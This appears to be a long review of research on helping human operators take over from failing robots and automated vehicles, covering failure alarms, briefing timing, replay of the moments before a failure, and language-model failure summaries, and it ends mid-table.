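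The boxes showed no uncertainty and marked only real road users. A real detector would put boxes around some shadows and miss some pedestrians. An operator who has learned to rely on boxes may then treat the unmarked parts of the picture as empty. Showing low-scoring detections would reveal some doubtful objects but add clutter, and the kitchen robot still couldn't outline a cable that its detector had missed completely.

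A display can also separate uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about what it will do. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people driving videos with separate visualisations for detecting pedestrians, recognising vehicles and predicting pedestrians' intentions. The study measured perceived safety, trust and workload over three days, but these ratings can't show whether the visualisations would help anyone take over.

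### Failure alarms for learned robot policies

The newest uncertainty signals come from research on getting robots to predict their own failures. Most of this research is on learned policies called vision-language-action models.

It is hard to say how many seconds of warning these alarms give. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes by the time the robot makes an obvious mistake or stops making progress, so an early alarm could give ten seconds of warning or none. By this standard, their detector improved a summary measure of early detection on unfamiliar tasks by up to 30% over the best previous trained detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports detection time as a fraction of the longest run, which is also hard to convert into seconds of warning for an operator.

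*ActProbe* (2026) checks the movements that the policy predicts for warning signs, so it can raise an alarm before a person could see anything wrong. This is well suited to stopping a robot automatically, but an operator may check the video, see an ordinary scene and dismiss a correct alarm as false.

False alarms depend partly on how a system combines its detectors. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only when one detector flags unusual camera images and another flags uncertainty in the movements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when either of its two detectors is triggered. If each detector gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the combined rate can't exceed 5% when both are required, but could reach 10% when either is enough. However, accepting either also catches failures that only one detector notices. *Deployment-Time Reliability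 of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. It pairs a detector for erratic movement with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to catch robots that move smoothly but don't complete the task.

Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on false alarms and on missed or late warnings at the same time. On familiar tasks, their detector met both limits in every run where the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57–71% for other detectors. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the others, so an operator couldn't assume that a promised 10% false-alarm rate would hold in a new kitchen. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training detectors on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust to such changes.

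Even a detector that meets its targets can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

where π is the share of tasks that fail, β the share of failures that set off an alarm, and α the false-alarm rate on successful tasks. Suppose β is 80% and α is 10%. One of the policies that Ma and colleagues tested failed in about 46% of its runs, and at that rate 87% of the alarms would be correct. If a robot in service fails in only 5% of its tasks, 30% would be. Its operator would then answer more than two false alarms for every real one and might well start to ignore them.

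Podolinsky and colleagues also predict the type of failure from a list of ten that includes failed grasps and failed placements. On unfamiliar tasks, the true type was among the detector's top three predictions up to 44% more often than if it had always chosen the most common types. This gives an operator more information than an alarm alone, but "failed grasp" doesn't distinguish a cup that slipped from a cup caught on a cable.

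So far, these alarms mostly go to other software. Podolinsky and colleagues use theirs to steer the policy away from failure, and *AEGIS* (2026) uses its alarm to hand the task to a stronger policy. *AEGIS* warns that "accurate prediction does not imply effective prevention", which applies at least as much when the alarm goes to a human operator. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether any of these scores helps a person take over a robot.

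### A place to look or a warning to be careful

An overall failure score can help an operator with several robots decide which one to watch while they are still working. Once a robot has stopped and asked for help, a score such as "82% likely to fail" adds almost nothing, however well calibrated it is, because the operator already knows that something is wrong.

A display of uncertainty is more useful to a newly arrived operator when it points to something they can check. An outline around the cup's handle, with the words "unrecognised object touching cup", would direct them to the cable. The message "Weight of cup uncertain" would be less direct but would still give them a reason to question the diagnosis. The experiment with highlighted road users suggests marking only one or two such places, preferably ones the operator might otherwise overlook.

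A general warning can still work, as it did with the heartbeat display, if the operator has only one sensible place to look and enough time to look there. The kitchen operator has to consider the arm, the cup, the base and the child, so a general warning mostly prompts them to spend longer on all four.

The timing of a failure score might also help the operator after a stop. If the score began to climb four seconds before the arm stopped, the operator would know which moment to examine first. But the detector would have to time the failure accurately, and Ma and colleagues show examples in which an earlier detector, SAFE, raised its alarm too early or too late. SAFE was trained on recordings in which every moment of a failed run was labelled a failure, including those before anything went wrong.

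## Experiments on timing: continuous display, on request, or at the handover

A failure score that starts to climb four seconds before the kitchen robot stops can warn an operator who is watching, but one who is busy with another robot will miss it. Designers therefore have to decide when to show information as well as what to show. They can leave it on the screen all the time, let the operator call it up, or show it only when the robot requests help.

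The main argument for a continuous display is that an operator who watches it has done much of the preparation for a takeover before anything fails. The heartbeat display, for example, had already led drivers to look at the road. A continuous display can also help when a robot doesn't detect its own failure, because the operator then gets no takeover request or briefing.

Showing the information only at the handover suits an operator who wasn't watching, and it avoids clutter during the months when nothing fails. As an invented example, suppose an operator spends 180 seconds of each hour (5%) glancing at a continuous display, and the display saves 6 seconds more per takeover than a briefing would. The robot would have to hand over 30 times an hour for the operator to recover that time. This comparison is crude, because a second matters more in an emergency than during quiet supervision, but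 it shows why a continuous display is harder to justify for a robot that rarely fails.

An on-request display lets operators decide whether to read an explanation, and they can assess what they already understand better than the software can. An operator who saw the cup snag can skip the explanation, while one who has just arrived can open it. But operators have to realise that they are missing something, and one who is wrongly sure that the cup is heavy has no reason to open the explanation.

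### Pilots who shared tasks with a computer

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. On a desktop simulator, the aviators did four jobs at once: they put out warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of jobs in progress. It could take over a job when the estimate was too high and give one back when it was too low.

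Each aviator completed four 10-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two kinds of handoff. The transparent display had a panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching automation on and off, and gave the aviator some control over how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the aviator decided whether to make it. When they were forced, the software made them and the aviator couldn't overrule it.

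"Handoff" here mostly means giving a job to the automation, the opposite of a takeover. Vogl and colleagues describe the comparison as one between voluntary and forced activation. Jobs also came back to the aviators under the same rules, but the experiment measured nothing specifically at that moment, such as how long an aviator took to pick up a returned job or whether the aviator knew what state it was in. The researchers scored performance and eye movements over whole sessions, asked SAGAT questions when the simulation froze, and collected NASA-TLX ratings afterwards. The aviators had also been at the same screen throughout, so they never had to catch up on a situation they hadn't seen.

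The reported effects are large. The table gives them as η² (eta squared), roughly the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for after setting aside differences between individuals.

| Combined measure | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handoff | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
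| Trust | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 | 0.10 (not significant) |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload, that opaque displays led to better comprehension and projection, and that voluntary handoffs improved comprehension the most. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handoffs as the default, with transparency available on demand. But η² measures the size of a difference and not its direction, and several of the averages in the same report show the opposite of what they conclude.

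| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

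As the researchers say, comprehension was better with the opaque display (η² = 0.35 for this measure alone), but projection scores were about twice as high with the transparent one (η² = 0.62). The aviators also multitasked more efficiently with the transparent display (η² = 0.92) and did better at putting out the warning lights (η² = 0.46). Those were the only two of the ten workload measures that differed significantly, and neither is evidence that transparency made the work harder.

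The statistical method may have caused the mismatch. The workload analysis combined the ten measures into principal components, which are weighted sums whose signs are arbitrary, so a higher combined score can mean lower workload. The mismatch could also be a labelling error, because the report reverses some scores so that higher always means more workload. Either way, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload.

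The evidence that voluntary handoffs improve comprehension is stronger. Scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones (η² = 0.63). However, one comprehension question was about which jobs the software had taken over in the previous round, which is easier to remember for someone who pressed the switches. Asking before returning control may therefore help people keep track of who is doing what. This would be useful in the kitchen, where the operator needs to know who is steering the base, but it wouldn't tell them why the arm stopped.

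### Less time to decide, or a choice of display

Operators briefed at the handover have to read the briefing and decide under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the Western Australian vehicle-selection task. The more transparent display improved accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings. The shorter limit lowered accuracy and raised workload, and transparency didn't reduce that harm. Designers therefore can't expect a fuller explanation to make up for a later warning.

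The same research group later tested whether people use an explanation better when they have asked for it (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*). They reasoned that someone who chooses to see more information must consider it valuable, and so may read it more carefully and catch more wrong advice.

In the first of their two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions with advice that was right 80% of the time. The students had a simple display for 50 missions and a detailed one for another 50, and chose between the two for each of the remaining 50. Across the two experiments, people chose the detailed display on 41% of missions, and chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult. The stakes did not affect their choice, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of a cash bonus.

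People did not use the advice more accurately when they had the choice than when either display was fixed. The fixed detailed display sped up decisions but didn't improve accuracy either, so these experiments were poorly suited to testing whether choice improves accuracy. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results of their studies using this task, they still found that transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

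The 41% may also be higher than it would be in a working system. Participants in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask for details, so the researchers made the information appear without delay or added clutter. An operator who had to open another window and wait for it to load might ask less often.

In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people asked for more information more often, choosing high transparency on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and their accuracy was similar. This is a reason not to force an operator through every item of a briefing, but it doesn't show that information on request works better than information already on the screen.

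### Takeover requests that give a reason

Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested briefings at the moment of handover. Their online experiment had 400 participants and did not require drone experience. Each participant watched ten videos of a drone that flew itself for 20 to 30 seconds before getting into trouble. In one scenario, strong wind at high altitude made the drone unstable near a mountain. The right response was to descend out of the wind, but someone looking only at the camera picture might climb to avoid the mountain.

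In every version of the experiment, icons around the picture showed wind speed, altitude, battery level and other readings. The simplest takeover request added only beeps. Another also highlighted the relevant icons, and a third added a spoken sentence, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude", which took 3.2 seconds. The request phase lasted 10 seconds, and people then had 7 seconds to choose one of six actions.

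| Takeover request | Correct choices, all 20 scenarios | Correct choices, 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 49% | 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51% | 57% |
| Highlighted icons and spoken sentence | 57% | 68% |

The spoken version was significantly more accurate than both alternatives in the 13 selected scenarios. But Gundappa and colleagues left out the other seven after examining the results, so the gain of 8 percentage points across all 20 scenarios is a fairer estimate than the 19 points in the selected 13.

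In five of the excluded scenarios, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path. Many people chose to land immediately, although an icon showed that landing there was impossible. The briefing had drawn their attention to the fault but not to that icon. A briefing for the kitchen robot might therefore need to include "child near table" as well as "cable caught on cup", because the child's presence limits what the operator can safely do about the cable.

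Whichever request they received, people took about 3 seconds to choose after the 10-second request ended, so they acted about 13 seconds after the first beep. Another version shortened the example sentence to "Strong wind! High altitude!", which took 2.1 seconds. It made people neither faster nor more accurate, but the request phase had a fixed length, so the 1.1 seconds saved couldn't have led to an earlier decision. An operator who could act as soon as the message ended might benefit from the shorter version.

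This experiment partly tests whether a briefing adds anything to a continuous display. The icons were always visible, and the briefing sentence repeated information that some of them already showed. The improvement therefore came from picking out the relevant readings at the right moment. But no participant received the briefing without the icons, and all of them had watched the drone before it got into trouble.

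An explanation may work better before the handover than during it. Gundappa and colleagues summarise several driving experiments on this. In one from 2015, drivers took longer to grab the wheel if an explanation came at the same time as the takeover request. In another, drivers preferred to get the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the takeover request 15 seconds before it. Early explanations of the right manoeuvre have also led to faster responses and a longer time to collision. A robot that stops without warning can't explain early, but one with a good failure detector might be able to send the briefing a few seconds before the request.

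The operator also has to notice the request. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 29 drivers in a simulator. Takeover requests appeared either in the driver's line of sight or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel, 7 seconds before a collision. The researchers divided the drivers into two groups by their eye movements. The group that spent less time looking at the road missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet, while the other group missed four. When the less attentive drivers responded, they took an average of 2.4 seconds with the line-of-sight display and 2.8 seconds with the tablet. The other group took about 2.7 seconds with either.

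In a second study, 37 drivers had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. Based on both studies, Gomaa and colleagues suggest that cars should adapt their requests to the circumstances, for example by giving longer notice and using the line-of-sight display for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings. The experiments compared the timing and position of requests, so they don't show whether adding a reason to the request would help.

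### Remote operators who arrive without context

Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, tested a takeover display on people whose situation was closer to the kitchen operator's. Eighteen people viewed scenes recorded by real automated vehicles, in which an obstacle or a road closure prompted a takeover request. They had to press a button once they understood each scene well enough to take control. For some scenes, a display highlighted the obstacle and showed a map, a laser scan of the surroundings and other road users' predicted paths.

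| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 17.0 seconds | 35.1 seconds |
| SAGAT score | 31% | 51% |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 53.6 | 51.9 |

The display doubled the takeover time, adding 18 seconds, but significantly improved awareness, by 20 percentage points. Workload hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from looking for longer. In Graf's regression analysis, each extra second was associated with about half a percentage point more awareness. If looking longer caused this, the extra time would account for about 9 of the 20 points.

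These people also felt ready to take over when they could answer only about half the questions correctly. Graf estimates that an average operator would need up to 50 seconds to answer 60% correctly. People often quote 7 seconds for drivers, but that figure comes from a different test of awareness.

Graf next tested a much simpler display, a warning symbol beside the hazard on the video. The idea relies on earlier software that could predict an automated car's failures up to 7 seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Fifteen people looked at a simulated junction where unexpected roadworks blocked the car's path. Awareness averaged 40% with the symbol and 10% without it after 7 seconds, and 80% and 38% after 10 seconds.

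These gains are promising, but each average comes from only four or five people. Graf also concludes that the symbol reduced takeover time, but the experiment couldn't show this because it fixed how long people looked. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from the larger display because the scenes were different. Even so, it seems better to start by showing an operator who takes over a single marker on the cause, rather than a map and a laser scan, which could follow on request.

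Information after a stop can also help an operator decide to leave a vehicle alone. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators of automated vehicles normally received a visual alert 10 seconds after a vehicle halted. When the researchers removed the alert in some cases, operators became more likely to intervene, although the researchers had expected them to miss more cases where they needed to. They argue that clear feedback about the system's state counters the pressure to act by reassuring operators that doing nothing can be the right response. Takeover experiments would not show this benefit if every trial required the participant to act.

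### An experiment that would compare the two directly

None of these experiments gave the same operators the same information continuously in one condition and only at the handover in another, so they can't settle which timing is better.

A direct test could use a panel showing the robot's goal, its last three actions, the reason it stopped and anything still moving. In the continuous condition, the panel would stay on the screen and update as the robot worked. In the handover condition, the same panel would appear in the same place with the takeover request. A third condition would provide only video, to show whether the panel helped at all. Each operator would use all three in varying order, with different failures each time. Operators would already be watching the robot in half the trials and would switch from another robot in the other half.

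To new arrivals, the two panels would look the same at the moment of takeover. Any difference in results would have to come from the operator's longer experience with the continuous panel, which might make it quicker to read or easier to ignore. Operators who had been watching should do better with the continuous panel, and the experiment would measure how many seconds it saved them.

The experiment should record takeover time, time to understanding and whether the operator chose a safe action. Some of the stated reasons should be wrong, so that the researchers can also measure hit rates and correct rejection rates. To measure how much the continuous panel distracts operators, they should record how often operators looked at it when nothing was wrong, and what they missed on other robots while looking at it.

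A study of this kind would need more people than the Army experiment. Suppose the difference in time to understanding between the two panels has a standard deviation of 10 seconds across operators. An 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 seconds, at the 5% significance level, would then require about 32 operators. Testing whether the difference is 5 seconds larger for operators who were watching than for new arrivals would take roughly twice as many, because that estimate combines two noisy differences. The study should also run for weeks, with failures about as rare as they are in service, because a 10-minute session can't show whether people stop noticing a panel they have seen every day for a month.

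## Experiments on replaying the seconds before a failure

An operator who arrives after the kitchen robot has stopped didn't see the cup snag, but the robot's cameras may have recorded it. If the robot kept the video, the operator can watch the cable catch the handle instead of having to infer what happened from a picture of a motionless arm.

To allow a replay, the robot stores the latest seconds of video and sensor readings in a rolling buffer, where new data constantly replaces the oldest. When the robot requests help, software copies the buffer, trims it and plays it to the operator. A designer has to choose the replay's length, the number of cameras, the playback speed and whether to mark important events.

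The buffer needs to hold more than the operator will watch. Suppose the cable catches the handle, the arm pulls for 4 seconds, and the software spends another 12 seconds on two more attempts before it requests help. A replay of the last 10 seconds would start 6 seconds after the snag and show mostly the repeated attempts. The software could instead save the last minute and start the replay just before the lifting force first rose, but it would have to identify that moment correctly.

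Sending the replay also takes time. Three cameras that each produce 5 megabits per second fill a 20-second buffer with 300 megabits, which would take 30 seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link. Sending ten seconds of video from one camera would take 5 seconds. The operator avoids this wait if their building already receives and records the live video.

### Help requests from a construction team

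The replay experiment most like the kitchen comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where a team of robots assembled a square frame from beams and connecting nodes. A crane braced each node to stop it rolling away, a mobile arm docked a beam into it, and a third robot, the Roving Eye, tracked their positions with cameras. The robots worked alone until one requested help from a remote operator, who might not have been watching.

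In *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006) tested which replay would best prepare an operator to take over from a robot. Participants understood the situation fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of video from one camera, and most accurately with 10 seconds from three cameras.

A longer account by the same team, apparently of the same experiment, describes the test. The 32 participants first saw one example of each of seven kinds of failure. In each trial, they watched a 5-, 10- or 20-second recording of an attempted docking, or saw a single still picture, and chose the type of failure from a list. Between trials, they played a video game to keep their minds off the robots. Some trials showed only the view from the Roving Eye, while others added a computer drawing of the beam and node, two more camera views, or both. Each person tried 4 of the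 16 combinations, so only about eight people saw each one.

The best evidence for replay comes from comparing it with the still picture. People identified the failure significantly faster with 5 or 10 seconds of video than with the still picture, even though their times included watching the video. Of the two replays, only the 10-second one also made them significantly more accurate.

People were significantly slower with 20 seconds of video than with 5 or 10. The team suggests that people can take in and remember only a limited amount, but a simpler explanation is that participants couldn't answer until the recording had finished, so they had to watch the 20-second version for 10 seconds longer than the 10-second one. An operator who could stop the replay as soon as they recognised the failure might lose much less time.

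The shorter account reports the best accuracy with a 10-second replay and the longer account with a 20-second one, though the longer account reports no significant difference between the two lengths. Ten seconds therefore looks like a reasonable starting point for similar work, but the evidence doesn't rule out a further gain from 20.

Adding two cameras made people slower and more accurate, while adding the drawing to the single camera did not significantly change speed or accuracy. In a later summary in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, Simmons, Singh and colleagues report that beyond some point more data only slows the operator's response. This fits the response times but omits the accuracy people gained from the extra cameras.

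Whether the slower replay is worth it depends on the cost of a wrong diagnosis. If a replay leads to a diagnosis after T seconds, a share a of those diagnoses are right, and a wrong one wastes M seconds, the average total is

T + (1 − a)M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short replay lets operators diagnose a failure with 70% accuracy in 15 seconds, and a longer one with 85% accuracy in 25 seconds. The longer replay saves time overall if a wrong diagnosis wastes more than about 67 seconds. A construction robot that backs off and tries the wrong repair could easily lose that much time.

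Replay length also affects whether a robot should request help. Simmons and colleagues explain that each robot compared its past performance with the operator's to decide whether trying again would be more efficient than asking for help. A fair comparison has to include the time the operator spends watching the replay.

These participants had an easier job than the kitchen operator because they knew all seven possible failures in advance and didn't have to fix anything. The experiment comes close to measuring time to understanding, but only for understanding what is wrong.

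### Fifty aircraft at 20 times speed

Replay did badly in an experiment on air defence. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people monitored a map of about 50 aircraft around a warship. They had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft suddenly losing height or turning towards the ship. In each of three 15-minute sessions, the screen went blank without warning three times for 30 seconds and twice for 2 minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

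The researchers divided participants between five displays:

- the live map, with a panel of data about any aircraft they selected
- the same map with a replay button, which showed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed
- a replay that also marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle and a popping sound
- red triangles and sounds on the live map, without a replay
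- a table that listed each change as it happened, giving the time, the aircraft and a short description

Selecting a row in the table circled the aircraft on the map. The average times for three of the displays were as follows.

| Display | Seconds to report a change that happened on screen | Seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 17 | 23 |
| Map with plain replay | 22 | 32 |
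| Map with table of changes | 1 | 10 |

These times cover only correct reports and exclude the time when the screen was blank. Across all changes, people with the table were 57% faster than people with only the map, and they missed no changes. In an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, people were significantly slower with the plain replay than with any other display.

The replay also didn't seem to help people find more changes. Those who had it reported only half of the changes that happened during the interruptions. People without any aid found about as many, since they missed up to 48% of such changes according to *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006).

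People used the replay button often anyway. They pressed the plain version 31 to 34 times per session on average, about six times per interruption, and as often in the last session as in the first. Operators' enthusiasm for a replay tool is therefore poor evidence that it works. St. John and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot changes and so trust realistic displays too much.

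On the live map, the red triangles led to few missed changes but more wrong reports than any other display, because they showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and participants often guessed. A mark on the kitchen robot's video could cause the same problem if it pointed to the cup without giving a reason.

The simulation generated the aircraft's movements, so the software could detect every change, and the table listed exactly the changes that participants had to report. A similar table for the kitchen robot wouldn't have that advantage. It might record that the lifting force reached its limit and the arm stopped, but it wouldn't include the cable if the software hadn't detected it. The video would at least give the operator a chance to see the cable.

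St. John and Smallman acknowledge that automatic detection brings problems of trust and reliability, but they still recommend it. They suggest that simple "trip wires" can alert a person to important changes that need closer inspection. In the kitchen, a trip wire could be a limit on lifting force or on the distance between the base and the nearest person. Their experiment didn't test what happens when some entries are missing or wrong.

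### Why replay worked in one case and not the other

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that matters for replay.

| | Construction robots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What people looked for | The cause of one failure | Every significant change |
| What they had to watch | A beam and a node | About 50 aircraft |
| Period replayed | 5 to 20 seconds | Everything since the last interruption began |
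| Playback speed | Normal | 20 times normal |
| Display without replay | A still picture | A live map |
| Events during the replay | None | Aircraft kept moving |

There are so many differences that nobody can say how much each one contributed, but attention is probably a large part of it. At 20 times speed, a 2-minute interruption takes 6 seconds to replay and contains five or six changes, so a viewer has to notice about one change a second among 50 moving symbols. People watching the docking videos already knew where to look.

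The right playback speed depends on how fast things happen. The aircraft moved across the screen so slowly that a replay at normal speed would have been nearly useless. But a robot's failure can be over in a moment. If a cup slips from the gripper in 0.3 seconds, a replay at 20 times speed would show the slip for 15 milliseconds, less than one frame on a 60-hertz screen. Normal speed is a safer default for a robot arm, perhaps with slow motion for the moment of failure.

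The live map also explains why replay was not worthwhile for the people monitoring aircraft. Much of what they needed was still visible, since an aircraft just inside a warning circle around the ship had probably just crossed it. These crossings made up 52% of the changes. A picture of a stopped robot arm gives fewer clues about what the arm did before it stopped.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering the task afterwards, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. Without an aid, people detect changes by comparing the present scene with the one they remember. The participants who monitored aircraft had seen the earlier scene, but an operator who has never worked in this kitchen has nothing to compare it with. Replay may therefore help a new arrival more than someone returning to a familiar screen,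 although neither experiment tested this.

Like the construction task, the kitchen failure involves one arm, one cause and a short relevant period. But the base and the child are still moving, as the aircraft were. St. John and Smallman point out that watching a replay distracts people from live events and so lengthens the interruption. If the base is moving forward at 2 cm per second, it will travel 20 cm during a 10-second replay. The robot should stop the base before the replay starts, if that is safe, and the display should keep the live picture visible beside the replay.

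The aircraft experiment is the better guide for an operator returning to several robots after a few minutes away. A list of which robots have stopped and what each was doing would save the operator from searching several recordings.

### Marking events on a timeline

A timeline can combine a list with a replay by showing each event as an icon that the operator selects to see more. Scott, Mercier and colleagues designed one in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006) because, in their view, the replay tool in the aircraft experiment neither highlighted events nor let people choose which ones to replay. Only the plain version lacked highlighting, since another version marked the changed aircraft. People missed fewer changes with the marked replay than with the plain one, but more than with the table.

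Scott and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated drones and interrupted each student six times for about 2 minutes. All the students had a list of past messages. One group also had a timeline where they could select an event's icon to see the map as it was when the event happened. A second group had the same timeline but could also replay any period at about 10 times normal speed. A third group had no timeline.

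One situation shows why the past can matter even when the present is fully visible. A dangerous area appeared on a drone's route, and the student had to send the drone around it. Either side looked possible on the current map. The northern route was better because the area had been drifting south during the interruption, but only someone who knew that history could tell.

The timelines had no significant effect on recovery time, which is unsurprising with nine people. Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events, compared with 75% for those without. Scott and colleagues also describe decisions in simple situations as significantly more accurate with the aids, but their p-value of 0.102 is just above their own lenient threshold of 0.1. In complex situations, students tended to recover sooner by jumping between events than by playing the animation, perhaps because they could skip the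 time between events.

Two later experiments tested a timeline for a mission commander who oversees a team of drone operators protecting a convoy. The timeline showed 10 minutes of past events and 5 minutes of predicted ones, including attacks on the convoy, lost drones and air strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy. Selecting an attack marked its location on the main map but showed no video.

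| Experiment | People | Length of interruption | Recovery time with timeline | Recovery time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 12 | 1 minute | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sasangohar | 24 | 2 minutes | 9.8 seconds | 28.0 seconds |

The first of these, *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007), found no significant gain in speed or accuracy from the timeline. Only two participants interacted with it, and many relied on their memory of the map. In complex situations, participants with military experience averaged 36 seconds with the timeline and 11 without it. Only five of the 12 participants had such experience, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

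Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, made the mission harder, lengthened the interruptions and gave people an absorbing map puzzle during them. This time, everyone used the timeline. With it, they made their first decision about 18 seconds sooner and made better decisions, in both simple and complex situations. Their recovery times also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 12.1 seconds to 3.6.

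In interviews afterwards, participants were mostly concerned with the immediate situation and said they rarely used the history. They found the schedule of coming strikes, which was on the main map, more useful. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a short list of current and approaching problems, so the result is not strong evidence for showing operators the past.

A follow-up with 14 people weakly supports the same conclusion. Sasangohar moved the timeline onto the main map and cut its history to 2 minutes. Overall, people were not significantly slower or less accurate than with the original version. But the interruptions lasted only 2 minutes, so the shorter history still covered everything people had missed. The effect of moving the timeline also differed between simple and complex decisions.

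Adding icons to a timeline doesn't always help. Some of Scott's students found the timeline cluttered, and they relied mainly on the icons for targets and threats because these affected their decisions. In simple situations, the students also tended to recover more slowly with an aid than without one, perhaps because they checked the timeline before doing something obvious. For the kitchen robot, it would be worth marking the first contact with the cup, the rise in lifting force and the stop, but not every small correction of the wrist.

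Designers also have to decide when the operator sees these marks. In another task, supervising a mission, St. John and Smallman found that people did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately than when they had to select them first. They suggest that clutter matters less just after an interruption, because catching up is then the operator's main job. This favours showing the few important marks on the replay from the start.

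### Replaying movement, and using the switch between robots

Video can't show how hard a robot was pulling. *Kinesthetic replay for error diagnosis in time-delayed teleoperation* (Stein and Paul, 1993) describes a replay that operators could feel, developed for robots controlled over a link with a long delay. After an error, the operator could hold the hand controller while it retraced the motions that led up to the error. The controller could move only along the robot's path, which left its other directions of movement free to convey further physical information.

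Stein and Paul report experiments indicating that the replay was useful for diagnosing errors. In the kitchen, a similar replay might let the operator feel the cup rise freely for a few centimetres and then catch, which would suggest a snag more strongly than a heavy cup. The robot would need to record joint positions and forces along with the video, and the operator would need a suitable handheld controller. An operator who normally answers requests with a mouse couldn't feel the replay, but a graph of the lifting force below the video could convey some of the same information.

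An operator who switches between robots also has to wait, at least briefly, for the new view. In *What happened while I was away?*, Seo and Young (2021) propose using the transition to highlight what happened in the operator's absence, the robot's current state and how this robot differs from the last one. They compare this with the way films and video games help viewers follow a change of scene. The paper presents the idea and a first exploration of it, so the benefit to operators has yet to be measured.

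No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared replay lengths or speeds for remote vehicle operators or for people who take over humanoid robots. These machines can carry many more cameras than the construction team's, so the choice of view matters more. Software can now also turn a recording into a written account. A test would need to include failures that participants hadn't seen in training, because recognising one of seven familiar faults in a 10-second replay is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar problem such as a lamp cable.

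## Tests of language-model summaries of robot failures

An operator who joins the kitchen robot after it has stopped could read an account of what happened instead of watching a replay. A sentence such as "The robot lifted the cup, met resistance and stopped" takes two or three seconds to read and can include readings such as the force on the arm. Nobody at a remote-assistance centre has time to write such accounts for every robot, so researchers have turned to large language models, which can write them from whatever data the robot recorded.

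### From sensor readings to sentences

Two systems set the pattern for this work. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, presented a system of that name that explains a robot's failures afterwards. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, followed with RONAR, which describes a household robot's work as it goes along. The process has roughly four steps:

1. The software lines up the recordings in time. RONAR takes a snapshot every 0.2 seconds, using the reading from each sensor that is closest to that moment.
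2. It picks out key moments, because a few minutes of snapshots would produce far too much text.
3. It turns each key moment into a short description of the objects in view, the state of the robot and the current step of its plan.
4. A language model takes these descriptions and produces the account.

The second step, selecting key moments, can already miss the failure. REFLECT keeps a moment when the relationships between objects change, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. RONAR keeps every moment when the robot changes from one step to another. It also adds up above-average movement in the camera picture and the joints, and keeps a moment whenever the total reaches a threshold. Wang and colleagues checked how often a key moment fell within 1.5 seconds of a real failure.

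| How the software chose key moments | Average number per recording | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of step in the plan | 12 | 57% |
| Movement | 22 | 19% |
| Both | 30 | 62% |

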